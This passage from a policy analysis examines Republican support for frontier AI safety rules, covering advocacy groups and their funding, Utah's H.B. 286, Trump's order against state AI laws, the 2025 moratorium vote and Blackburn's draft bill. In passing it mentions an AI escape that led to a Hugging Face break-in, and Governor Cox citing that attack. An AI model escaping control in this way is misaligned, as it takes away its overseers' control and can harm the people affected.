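The PAC's worst Republican result was probably in Florida's 25th District, where it spent about $857,000 for Scott Singer and $740,000 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat Leading the Future had helped in the primaries (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Several other Republicans the PAC had supported also lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

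These defeats are weak evidence about AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. Leading the Future did better overall, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected, but it had spent mostly on safe seats.

### Three smaller groups

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, has the most conventional Republican career of the advocates here. He was an early Tea Party organizer and ran campaigns for several members of Congress, including Senator John Cornyn of Texas, according to Wikiwand's *Alliance for Secure AI*. The Alliance opposed the 2025 moratorium and Trump's December order against state AI laws. It has criticized Meta and OpenAI over harm to children, and in March 2026 it started a website that counts jobs lost to AI.

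In an interview with Woolf, Steinhauser's colleague Peyton Hornberger divided the wider movement's worries into "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential threats. The Alliance works on both. A conservative who supports it because of chatbots or layoffs may have no opinion about loss of control. But Steinhauser's own religious argument, that nothing should supersede human beings, is about the existential threat.

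He also heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which lobbies. The group filed a report in January (The Alliance for Secure AI Action, 2026) on the standard federal form, where filers give lobbying costs to the nearest $10,000 but don't have to provide a general list of donors. Private foundations list their grants in public tax filings, but the nonprofits that receive money generally don't have to name their donors. Outsiders therefore learn of a gift to the Alliance, or to an allied think tank such as the Institute for Family Studies, mainly when the giver discloses it.

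The AI Policy Network has the clearest focus on catastrophic risk. It lobbies Congress on issues including "extreme public-safety risks from uncontrolled superintelligence", and it reported $130,000 of lobbying through one firm across four filings, according to congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. Mark Beall directs its work with Congress and the executive branch. He was the Pentagon's first AI policy director and co-wrote a report on frontier AI risks for the State Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists. His background is in national security, and the evidence does not support calling him a Republican advocate. The group is bipartisan, and Beall has briefed House Democrats on superintelligence.

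The network disclosed some of its finances in a public appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly. It described itself as a 501(c)(4) that needed to fill a gap in its 2025 budget, and said about 65 percent of the money would pay its core staff. The appeal suggests a small operation that was short of cash, at least then, but it does not identify the other donors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation is Democratic-led and has no Republican founder, though it works with Republicans and publishes letters that conservatives sign. Carson co-founded it before he and Stewart started Public First. The group calls for binding federal standards and outside audits, and it criticized both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act as too weak. Its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, credits Hawley as one of the first lawmakers to demand that Congress kill the 2025 moratorium. MacKenzie told Woolf that AI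 had produced a "unique bipartisan activation" in Congress.

### Humans First and the state lobbyists

Humans First, which organized the May 2026 letter to Trump, is the easiest conservative-led group to portray as a front. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, and had early funding from Open Philanthropy, which the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz finances.

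In March 2026 Humans First was still trying to unite left and right. Joe Allen, Steve Bannon's colleague, spoke for the right at a meeting in a New York church hall, and one of the organizers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who had helped organize the rally that preceded the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative newsletter publisher, wrote that you can't change a real movement's ideology but "you can change the wrapper on a product".

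Kremer replied that the joint project had failed because left and right "operate in completely different ways". She said Humans First had separated from its parent before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz, adding, "I don't know who he is." She was still raising money and told the Examiner that she was not for sale.

Both accounts can be true. An organization that safety donors started can pass to a conservative who has her own reasons, and the Examiner produced no evidence that those donors still paid for it or chose its policy. But she had only recently taken up AI, and her stated reasons were that chatbots had manipulated children and that AI had helped adults commit crimes or take their own lives. The letter's main request concerned models that could help build bioweapons, so it is reasonable to suspect that someone with a longer history in AI safety supplied that part.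 Still, the 61 signatories included people such as Bannon, who had attacked the AI companies for more than a year.

Similar questions arise about Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two groups that lobby in Republican states. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, and its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that both groups hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm in early January 2026, and that a Republican introduced a safety-plan bill in the state on 15 January. That month Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of a Republican legislator in Utah, who introduced a similar bill days later. The groups also hired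 lobbyists in Tennessee before Republicans there introduced a similar bill.

The timing suggests that the two groups helped plan the bills. It is much weaker evidence that they bought the sponsors, because lobbyists normally register before a bill they expect to work on is introduced, and advocacy groups of every kind bring draft laws to legislators. Encode responded that it works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that much of the interest came from officials who had approached it. If so, its money helped Republicans do what they already wanted, but the group didn't name the officials, so the claim is hard to check.

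### Before and after the money

Mike Watson is research director of the Capital Research Center, which investigates the funding of liberal causes. In 2021, well before this dispute, he suggested a sensible test for conservative groups that take liberal money. He saw nothing inherently wrong with taking it, but thought skepticism was warranted when "nominal conservatives start rushing to the left" as the money arrived.

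Hawley passes this test easily. Beall probably does too, since he worked on frontier risks for the government before he lobbied Congress about them. Stewart passes on protecting children from technology companies, but his demand for model testing first appears after he began organizing Public First. Steinhauser's earlier campaign work had little to do with AI, so his record isn't evidence either way. Kremer comes closest to the pattern Watson described, although she says no liberal money arrived.

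Watson's test does not distinguish people who took up the subject late because the technology is new from people who took it up for a salary. Few Republicans had any view of frontier models before 2023, and the Mythos and Hugging Face episodes gave people in both parties new reasons to form one. Opposing Trump is better evidence of sincerity, because it is unlikely to win favor with a president who remembers slights. Stewart publicly criticized his policy on state laws, and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed his December order.

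The charge also implies that the Republicans repeat their funders' positions, but several have taken different ones. Mealer preferred uniform national rules to the state authority that Public First Action defends. Bannon wanted to expel Chinese researchers. By February, when Anthropic was asking mainly for transparency, Hawley had already proposed making developers submit their models to the government for testing. Some people on the safety side complain instead that the money goes to Republicans who care too little about AI safety. A comment under Transformer's article on the undisclosed donors accused Public First Action of "funding MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. For Ricketts and Mealer, there is better support for that criticism than for the charge that they are fronts.

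## Republican state lawmakers and votes on frontier bills

All three state frontier laws passed under Democratic governors. Passing such a law where Republicans hold the majority would be a harder test of their support than an advert or an open letter. The best-documented attempt was in Utah in early 2026, when the Republican White House opposed a Republican legislator's frontier bill.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

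Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a few months after Congress had dropped the moratorium on state AI laws. According to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), the order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in federal court, arguing that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce or that federal law overrides them. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to identify "burdensome" state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices overrides state AI rules. States with laws the administration disliked could lose federal broadband money. Trump exempted child safety, local control over data centers, and states' own purchases of AI.

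A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so companies still had to obey state rules unless a court or Congress decided otherwise. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that there was no sign the administration had sued a state or withheld money, although the Justice Department had moved in April to join xAI's suit against Colorado. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them.

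The administration was supposed to identify existing laws, so Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that California's and New York's frontier laws would be among the first targets. The order gave the White House no legal way to stop a bill still before a legislature, leaving only political pressure, which works best on legislators of the president's own party.

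### The Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, introduced H.B. 286 on 20 January 2026. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, is also a Republican. Fiefia used to be a salesperson at Google, where he managed a team that helped companies use its early AI model. He says he learned there that "Big Tech cares about their bottom line" (Riccardi, 2026, *Trump Wants To Stop States From Regulating AI*). He now works for a cloud computing and AI company in Utah.

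Fiefia was presumably the Utah Republican who received $10,000 from Encode AI days before introducing a frontier bill. He had already wanted to regulate technology companies. In 2025 he wrote a law that requires social media services to let users move their data to a rival, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show where his interest in frontier models came from.

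The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) is the version the House considered. It covers developers that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, and defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. Most of these duties follow SB 53: a published safety plan, summaries of risk assessments, and reports of safety incidents, which would have gone to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These developers would also have had to publish and follow a separate child protection plan if they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use.

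The child protection plan is the largest addition to what California requires. A smaller one concerns loss of control. SB 53 requires a developer to report it only if it kills or injures someone, while Fiefia's bill would also have required a report if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in six months later might have met that condition, even though nobody was hurt.

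The Utah bill also allowed higher penalties for repeat violations. Its limit was $1 million for a first violation, which The Next Web gives as the overall maximum, and $3 million for each later one. SB 53 has a limit of $1 million for every violation. However, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, while the Utah bill would have required this only of large ones.

This bill gave little basis for David Sacks's worry that frontier rules will carry other political aims, since it contained nothing on discrimination or misinformation. It would have let the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy make rules on how to report incidents and when to accept federal reporting instead, but not on what goes in a safety plan. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a defense of the bill in the conservative Washington Examiner, stressed that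 the bill created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no private right of action. Employees punished for raising safety concerns could have sued, but otherwise only the attorney general could have enforced the bill's duties.

### How the bill died

A House committee approved the bill on 27 January by eight votes to none, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 5 February the bill reached the floor, where Fiefia argued for it mainly on child-safety grounds. He told the story of a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Fiefia said the company had released the chatbot early to beat a competitor and had ignored its own safety protocols, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah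 means putting it on hold.

On 12 February the White House sent its objection to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The White House's one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". Fiefia's bill stayed on hold until 3 March, when the House sent it back to the Rules Committee, and it failed when the session ended three days later. The timeline in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a legislation tracker's record of the bill, shows that it never left the House, although several news reports say it died in the Senate.

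UPR places the memo a few days before the House put the bill on hold, but PRIA's timeline places it a week after. If PRIA is right, the memo cannot explain the original delay, though private pressure might. Axios reported on 15 February that officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to go ahead. Melissa McKay, who works on policy for a Utah child-safety group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, said lawmakers would continue to study the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns. White House opposition was very probably the main reason the bill never got a vote, though some House leaders may have had their own doubts.

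The administration never publicly explained its objection to the bill. A source told Axios that officials had offered no changes that would make it acceptable, and that one of them had told Fiefia there was nothing he could do to satisfy the official. This is hard to reconcile with the child safety exemption in Trump's order, since much of the bill concerned child safety. A White House official told NPR, in a story published by WYSU (2026), that the White House had never told a state it could not legislate on child safety. If so, the objection was presumably to the frontier provisions, and Fiefia could have met it by deleting them. An official who thought the bill could not be fixed either saw those provisions as its main purpose or did not want to negotiate with a state at all.

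Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator who opposed the Utah bill, told Riccardi that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society and that he was skeptical of "anyone trying to scare society into regulations". He noted that the bill went beyond child safety to whistleblowers and public disclosure of risks, and said it would have driven Utah "out of the AI innovation business". That last claim is weak because the bill applied regardless of where a developer had its offices, and the same companies already had to publish similar plans under California law, so they would have gained little by leaving Utah.

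Fiefia also had a bill on chatbots, H.B. 438, which passed the House by 68 votes to 1 but failed in the Senate on 5 March by 12 votes to 15 (PRIA, 2026). Some of the resistance he met was therefore to regulating AI in general rather than to frontier rules. The House vote also shows that nearly all House Republicans would support an AI bill from Fiefia when their leaders let them vote on one.

### States' rights under a Republican president

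At a campaign event in April, someone asked Fiefia about defying the Trump administration. He replied, in Riccardi's paraphrase, that standing up for states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican was in power, because it demonstrated the principles involved. "I agree with a lot of what Trump says on taxes," he added. "I disagree with him on this."

Fiefia's states' rights argument is a good one about consistency. Republicans often appealed to states' rights against Democratic presidents, and if they stop under Trump, opponents can fairly say the appeal was only a tactic. But the argument is about who should decide, so it would protect bad state laws as well as good ones. It applies equally to H.B. 286 and to Colorado's discrimination law, which many Republicans dislike. A Republican could also accept the argument and still vote against Fiefia's bill.

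His defiance did not keep him from winning the Republican primary for a state Senate seat. On 23 June he beat McCay, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, after a campaign in which he attacked AI super PAC money, though voters may have had other reasons to prefer him. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He was senator-elect by the end of November, so he could introduce another frontier bill in 2027, in the chamber that had rejected his chatbot bill.

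Federal legislation might leave Fiefia little to introduce. In June he was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act that replaced it would still bar what Broadband Breakfast calls the core of H.B. 286, though not the child protection plan. Republicans such as Jay Obernolte and Fiefia want fairly similar duties for AI companies but disagree about whether Congress or the states should impose them. Lori Trahan's November outline would remove most of this conflict by setting a federal minimum.

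Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, supports federal AI rules alongside state ones. He defended the states' role in February, when the White House opposed Fiefia's bill, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). On 14 September, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, he published an open letter calling on Congress to require reports of serious safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and have independent evaluators examine frontier models. He also wanted to block sales of AI chips to China. He said these rules should be a "national floor — not a ceiling", according to Fox 13's *Gov. Cox calls on AI framework*.

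Cox was worried about catastrophic risk. He urged the laboratories to make sure that "model capability does not outpace controllability" and cited the Hugging Face attack, Rascon reports in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He said he was not asking for a moratorium. His letter is some of the clearest evidence that Democrats are not alone in wanting frontier safety rules, because he is a Republican governor who asked for binding duties on the day Trump ridiculed the danger. It is less detailed than Fiefia's bill, and Cox did not say who would do the evaluations or what would happen to a model that did badly.

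### The March 2026 letter

On 3 March 2026, the day the Utah House sent H.B. 286 back to the Rules Committee, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House's AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026), helped coordinate it. Thirteen signatories were from Ohio and two were from Utah, but Fiefia did not sign.

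They began by praising the administration's leadership on AI, then said they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon their bills. Their main argument was that states try out policies that can later inform national ones, and that blocking them undermines federalism, a constitutional principle conservatives have long defended. They asked the White House to stop obstructing state AI laws, "including those advanced by Republican legislatures", and to treat the states as partners.

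Very little of this concerns frontier risk. One phrase describes the bills under pressure as aimed at "mitigating risks at leading AI labs", which must refer at least partly to H.B. 286. The harms the signatories describe are deepfakes, manipulative design that affects young people, chatbots that people may mistake for humans, and data centers on local land. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and never use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic".

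The letter is good evidence that Republican legislators across the country would publicly object to White House pressure over state AI bills, one of which was a frontier bill. It does not show that all 51 signers support frontier safety rules, because a legislator who cared only about chatbots and federalism could have agreed with all of it.

### Bills in other Republican states

Other bills in Republican-led states met resistance from the White House, but most dealt with different subjects. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that included parental controls over chatbots and limits on using people's likenesses. It passed the state Senate, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, would not bring it up because he agreed with the White House about state AI laws. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett, who signed the March letter, was rewriting a bill to stop the law from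 ever treating an AI system as a person. Riccardi reports that the administration's resistance also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri.

| Bill | Subject | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Utah H.B. 286 | Catastrophic risk; chatbots used by minors | Approved 8–0 in a House committee; no floor vote |
| Utah H.B. 438 | Chatbots | Passed the House 68–1; failed in the Senate 12–15 |
| Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" | Parental controls, people's likenesses, chatbot disclosure | Passed the Senate; no House vote |
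| Ohio's personhood bill | Legal status of AI systems | Its sponsor was revising it in March 2026 |

Only the first of these is a frontier bill. The safety-plan bills that Republicans introduced in Nebraska and Tennessee in 2026 are also frontier bills, but neither state had a frontier law by December. Republican-led states did pass laws on chatbots that year. Levy lists Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska among the states that restricted how chatbots deal with the public, especially children. The White House had said it would not target child-safety laws, which made them easier for Republican legislatures to pass, but legislators probably also liked them more than frontier bills.

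### Republican votes where Democrats hold the majority

The strongest voting evidence comes from Illinois, where SB 315 passed with "nearly unanimous" support, according to Levy. That would have been impossible if Republicans had opposed it as a group. SB 315 is the strictest of the three state laws because it requires yearly outside audits. The Republicans who voted for it supported a legal duty on frontier developers in defiance of Trump's order, which shows that support for such rules is not limited to Democrats.

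The Republican votes for the Illinois bill are weaker evidence of how much those lawmakers cared. Democrats controlled the legislature and could have passed the bill without them, so a Republican could vote yes without deciding the outcome or taking much blame for it. A Republican might have voted yes out of conviction, in deference to a colleague who knows the subject, or to avoid being the one who voted against preventing a biological attack. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, is a Democrat, and Democrats decided when it came to a vote.

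A Republican who voted against SB 1047 may have doubted the danger of frontier AI, or may have feared it and objected to the bill's shutdown requirement or liability rules, as some conservative analysts did. Votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 are not comparable as a measure of opinion, because SB 53 required much less of companies. A Republican could consistently have opposed the first and supported the second.

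In California, New York and Illinois, a bill needs a majority of all members of each chamber, not just those voting, so abstaining has the same effect on the outcome as voting no. Legislators sometimes prefer to abstain because it leaves no recorded opposition for an opponent to quote. Comparing only ayes and noes therefore overstates a party's support for a bill, while counting every absence as opposition understates it, since some members are simply away.

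Roll calls in these states also cannot show whether Republicans would use their own power to put frontier safety on the agenda. Republicans had that power in Utah, where a committee voted 8–0 for H.B. 286, but the chamber's Republican leaders put the bill on hold before the full chamber could vote.

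## Catastrophic risk, or jobs, children and states' rights

Most Republican criticism of AI is about issues such as jobs, children and states' rights rather than catastrophic risk. The 51 state legislators who wrote to Trump in March 2026 mentioned the leading laboratories in only one phrase. A list of supporters of frontier safety rules that included every Republican critic of AI would be mostly wrong.

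A stricter count includes only people who, in a bill, letter, vote or public statement, name mass casualties or loss of control as a harm to prevent and ask for a legal duty on frontier model developers. Endorsing a bill counts as endorsing its contents, even if the person explained their support in one sentence. Asking companies to volunteer for testing is not enough. The count covers public positions, not private beliefs, and the date of each record matters because several of these people have changed position.

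### How the moratorium failed

The Senate's vote of 1 July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws best shows why the test is necessary. In May the House had passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package with much of Trump's domestic program that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Opposition grew only after the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the package, wrote on X that the provision was "a violation of state rights" and that she would have voted no if she had known about it. The Dispatch called hers the first significant vocal opposition from a Republican member.

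Ted Cruz wrote a Senate version that let states draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, said a loophole would put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk. Cruz replied that only states that wanted the money would have to pause regulation. His own state, Texas, had just enacted a broad AI law that the pause could affect.

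Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly on grounds of competition. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, warned that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups", in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The bill would have made states stop regulating without putting any federal rules in place of their laws, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed that it created "a single national standard for AI".

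On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the effort, and Spencer Cox of Utah signed. Three days later Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from Texas, sent a similar request to Cruz and John Cornyn, the state's US senators. The Dallas Express (2025) noted that Paxton's husband was running against Cornyn in a primary, which gave her letter extra political weight.

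Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been one of the firmest Republican opponents of the moratorium in the Senate, along with Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. She then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut it to five years and added limited exemptions. Woolf reported that the compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network recalled that at about one in the morning everyone on the Senate floor realized "that the votes weren't there". An amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell to strip the moratorium passed 99 to 1.

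Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Cruz, who had spent weeks promoting it, voted to remove it. Tillis told The Dispatch that China does not regulate AI province by province, and that state laws put "a little bit of water in our gas tank". Fourteen months later he was one of the Republicans who rejected Trump's claim that the danger from AI was a hoax, which would have been hard to predict from his vote.

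### What the opponents objected to

States' rights was the opponents' most widely shared argument. Paxton cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The governors called it "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned" for Congress to take away this power without a public debate. Doug Fiefia, who later sponsored Utah's frontier bill, said that ten years was "a lifetime in technology", and Dan Knodl, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Congress not to handcuff the states, according to Pluribus News' *GOP State Lawmakers Blast Federal AI Regulation Moratorium*.

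Some conservatives who want limited government find this unpersuasive because a state agency can also overreach. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* argues that the Texas law began with privacy and child protection and grew into a costly bureaucracy. It cites an official estimate that the law would cost the state's general fund $24.9 million over two years and add 20 employees. Both sides call themselves conservative, and neither side's argument depends on a view of catastrophic risk.

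Children were the most concrete concern. The governors cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and its rules on copyright and the use of a person's likeness. They also cited Utah's requirement that people be told when they are talking to an AI. Paxton, a former teacher and school counselor, told The Texas Tribune that she wanted Texas to lead in AI but not in "AI generated child porn". She also listed "preventing discrimination" among the state's achievements. David Sacks treats the same aim as a sign of woke regulation in Colorado.

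These harms do not require a frontier model. A small image generator that anyone can download can make abusive pictures of a child, and a chatbot built on last year's model can encourage a teenager to harm himself. The natural remedies are criminal penalties, age limits and duties on the companies that run the apps. A law that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not cover many of the products that worry Paxton.

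Hawley asked The Dispatch whether America would still have assistants, accountants, lawyers, factory workers and truck drivers, and said that if AI enthusiasts were right, the change would match the Industrial Revolution. Vice President JD Vance doubted that three million truck drivers would lose their jobs and worried more about people replacing friends with chatbots. Frontier safety rules would not resolve either worry. They might speed up job losses, since employers are more likely to adopt a model that has passed an outside audit.

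Bannon's objection was closest to the case for frontier rules. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," he told the Wall Street Journal. He objected to leaving companies with no outside check, whatever harm they might do, but did not ask for a particular one. None of the critics mentioned mass casualties or loss of control in these published objections to the moratorium.

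### Why the vote is weak evidence

The vote on 1 July 2025 kept the states free to regulate AI but imposed no duty on anyone. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, so the state AI laws it protected at the time dealt with other subjects. By November, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had counted 1,134 AI bills in the states that year, of which 131 had become law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The only frontier law among them was California's SB 53, which Newsom signed nearly three months after the vote.

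The size of the majority also overstates opposition to the moratorium, because senators who had supported it had little reason to vote to keep it once it was certain to fail. Cruz said later that month that it would "absolutely" come back. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a Democrat who helps lead the Senate's AI caucus, saw little appetite among Republicans "for having any guardrails", even after nearly all of them had voted to strip the moratorium.

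The vote did affect frontier rules. The House version would have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing theirs, while Cruz's version would have let them go ahead if they gave up the money. Senators concerned about deepfakes and truck drivers thus helped keep the way open for SB 53, though no one gave that as a reason for the vote.

### Blackburn's bill

Sen. Marsha Blackburn is the hardest of the moratorium's opponents to classify, because her federal AI bill has existed in two versions with different frontier provisions. The December 2025 version, outlined in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, would have required large developers to write and follow catastrophic-risk protocols and to publish reports on their frontier models. Employees could have reported safety incidents anonymously to the Department of Homeland Security, and companies trying to build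 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would have sent yearly progress reports to a new federal safety institute. In return, the bill would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk.

Blackburn released a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. Her office's section-by-section summary lists none of those four provisions, and no clause overriding state frontier laws. The draft still includes an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied.

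The program has the same name, department and basic duties as the one in S. 2938, Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the draft covers loss of control, weaponization, threats to critical infrastructure and erosion of civil liberties, all of which are in Hawley's definition of an adverse incident. Blackburn seems to have adopted nearly all of his bill. Her draft therefore passes the test, but it is weaker than her outline because it would not require developers to write or follow a safety plan. As in Hawley's bill, a company that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in testing.

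Catastrophic risk is a secondary subject in Blackburn's draft. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the bill as a way to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The evaluation program is listed last under communities, after reports on layoffs and protection against higher electricity bills. Other parts would make companies liable for harmful products, restrict children's chatbots, and require outside audits for bias against conservatives. Sacks complains that AI safety laws carry unrelated political aims. Blackburn's draft does too, though many of its aims are conservative.

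The nearly 300-page draft covered so many subjects that it was easy to find something to oppose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked two provisions in particular. One would declare that training AI on copyrighted work is never fair use, which is unrelated to frontier safety. The other would have the Energy Department study nationalization, an idea that also appears in S. 2938.

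Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when the law firm Manatt reviewed it in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. In November she was elected governor of Tennessee. She plans to stay in the Senate until she is sworn in and can then choose her interim replacement, according to WPLN News' *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (2026). Once she takes office, the bill will need another sponsor, and she could sign or veto a Tennessee frontier AI law.

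### Applying the test

The table applies the test to twelve conservatives prominent in these arguments, using the most specific text available for each.

| Person | Text relied on | Harm named | Duty on frontier developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Post supporting SB 1047, August 2024 | Mass casualties, through the bill | Safety tests, shutdown ability, audits | Passes for 2024; his 2026 plan is voluntary |
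| Josh Hawley | S. 2938, September 2025 | Loss of control, weaponization | Submit to federal testing | Passes |
| Steve Bannon | Letter to Trump, May 2026 | Bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure | Government approval before release | Passes |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Post on X, June 2025 | None; she cited states' rights | None | Fails |
| Marsha Blackburn | Draft bill, March 2026 | Loss of control, weaponization | Submit to federal evaluation | Passes, in a draft |
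| Jay Obernolte | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mass casualties, cyberattack, loss of control | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Passes |
| Ted Cruz | Post on X, 2026 | Biological or nuclear threats | None published | Names the harm only |
| Chris Stewart | Interview, June 2026 | "Potential threats", unspecified | Tests before release, possibly voluntary | Unclear |
| Doug Fiefia (Utah sponsor) | H.B. 286, January 2026 | Mass casualties, cyberattack, loss of control | Safety plans, incident reports | Passes |
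| Angela Paxton | Letters, June and November 2025 | Child abuse images; later, AGI and foreign cyberattacks | None | Fails on duty |
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders | Governors' letter, June 2025 | Sexual images, misuse of likenesses | None | Fails |
| Mike Rounds | Comments to The Dispatch, July 2025 | None; he cited patents and copyright | None | Fails |

Six of the twelve pass, and their support varies a good deal in strength. Obernolte and Hawley have introduced detailed bills in Congress, and Fiefia took his bill through a committee. Bannon signed a letter that others organized and has since asked Trump to act by executive order. Musk passes because of a single post that is more than two years old.

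Stewart is a borderline case. He qualifies if the platform of Public First Action, which he helped found, counts as his own position, but he has not made clear in his own statements whether the tests he wants should be compulsory. Cruz could qualify once he releases the text he was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

Paxton comes closer to supporting frontier safety regulation than Greene or Sanders do. In November 2025 she organized another letter asking Congress not to preempt state AI laws, signed by eight other Republicans and seven Democrats in the Texas Senate. According to Texas Policy Research, which opposed the letter, the signatories warned of rapid progress toward AGI, cyberattacks by foreign adversaries and harm to minors. They did not propose any duties for developers.

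Rounds, a South Dakota senator and then the Republican chair of the Senate's AI caucus, wanted one national policy that AI developers and patent holders had agreed on in advance. He fails the test because his interview contains no support for frontier rules, but it was mostly about intellectual property, so this doesn't show that he opposes them.

Positions on the 2025 moratorium are a poor guide to these results. Hawley, Bannon, Blackburn and Fiefia opposed the moratorium and pass the test, while Greene, Paxton and Sanders opposed it just as firmly and fail. Obernolte supported it, yet he is the main Republican author of the most detailed frontier bill in the House.

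Signing the governors' letter doesn't rule out support for frontier duties either. Cox signed it in June 2025 on the same grounds as Sanders, but his open letter to Congress in September 2026 would pass the test. Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* reports that Sanders, Cox and Ron DeSantis of Florida all resisted a later White House attempt to limit state AI laws through the annual defense bill. Of the three, only Cox has asked for frontier duties.

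### Separate causes or one coalition

Republicans' choices among these concerns are a reason to count them separately. Hawley's ban on AI companions for minors cleared its committee unanimously, but his S. 2938 still had no Republican co-sponsor in November 2025. Several Republican-led states restricted chatbots in 2026, but none enacted a frontier law. Politicians can evidently satisfy voters who worry about children without supporting any requirement concerning bioweapons.

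The opposing view is that all these critics share the premise that AI companies need limits they did not choose for themselves. Blackburn states it in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from her office. She argues that almost every industry must make its products, from airplanes and coffee pots to prescription drugs, safe by design, and that Big Tech is the one exception. She then discusses social media and children, but her argument does not depend on the victim being a child, and someone who accepts it has little reason to exempt a model that could help make a weapon.

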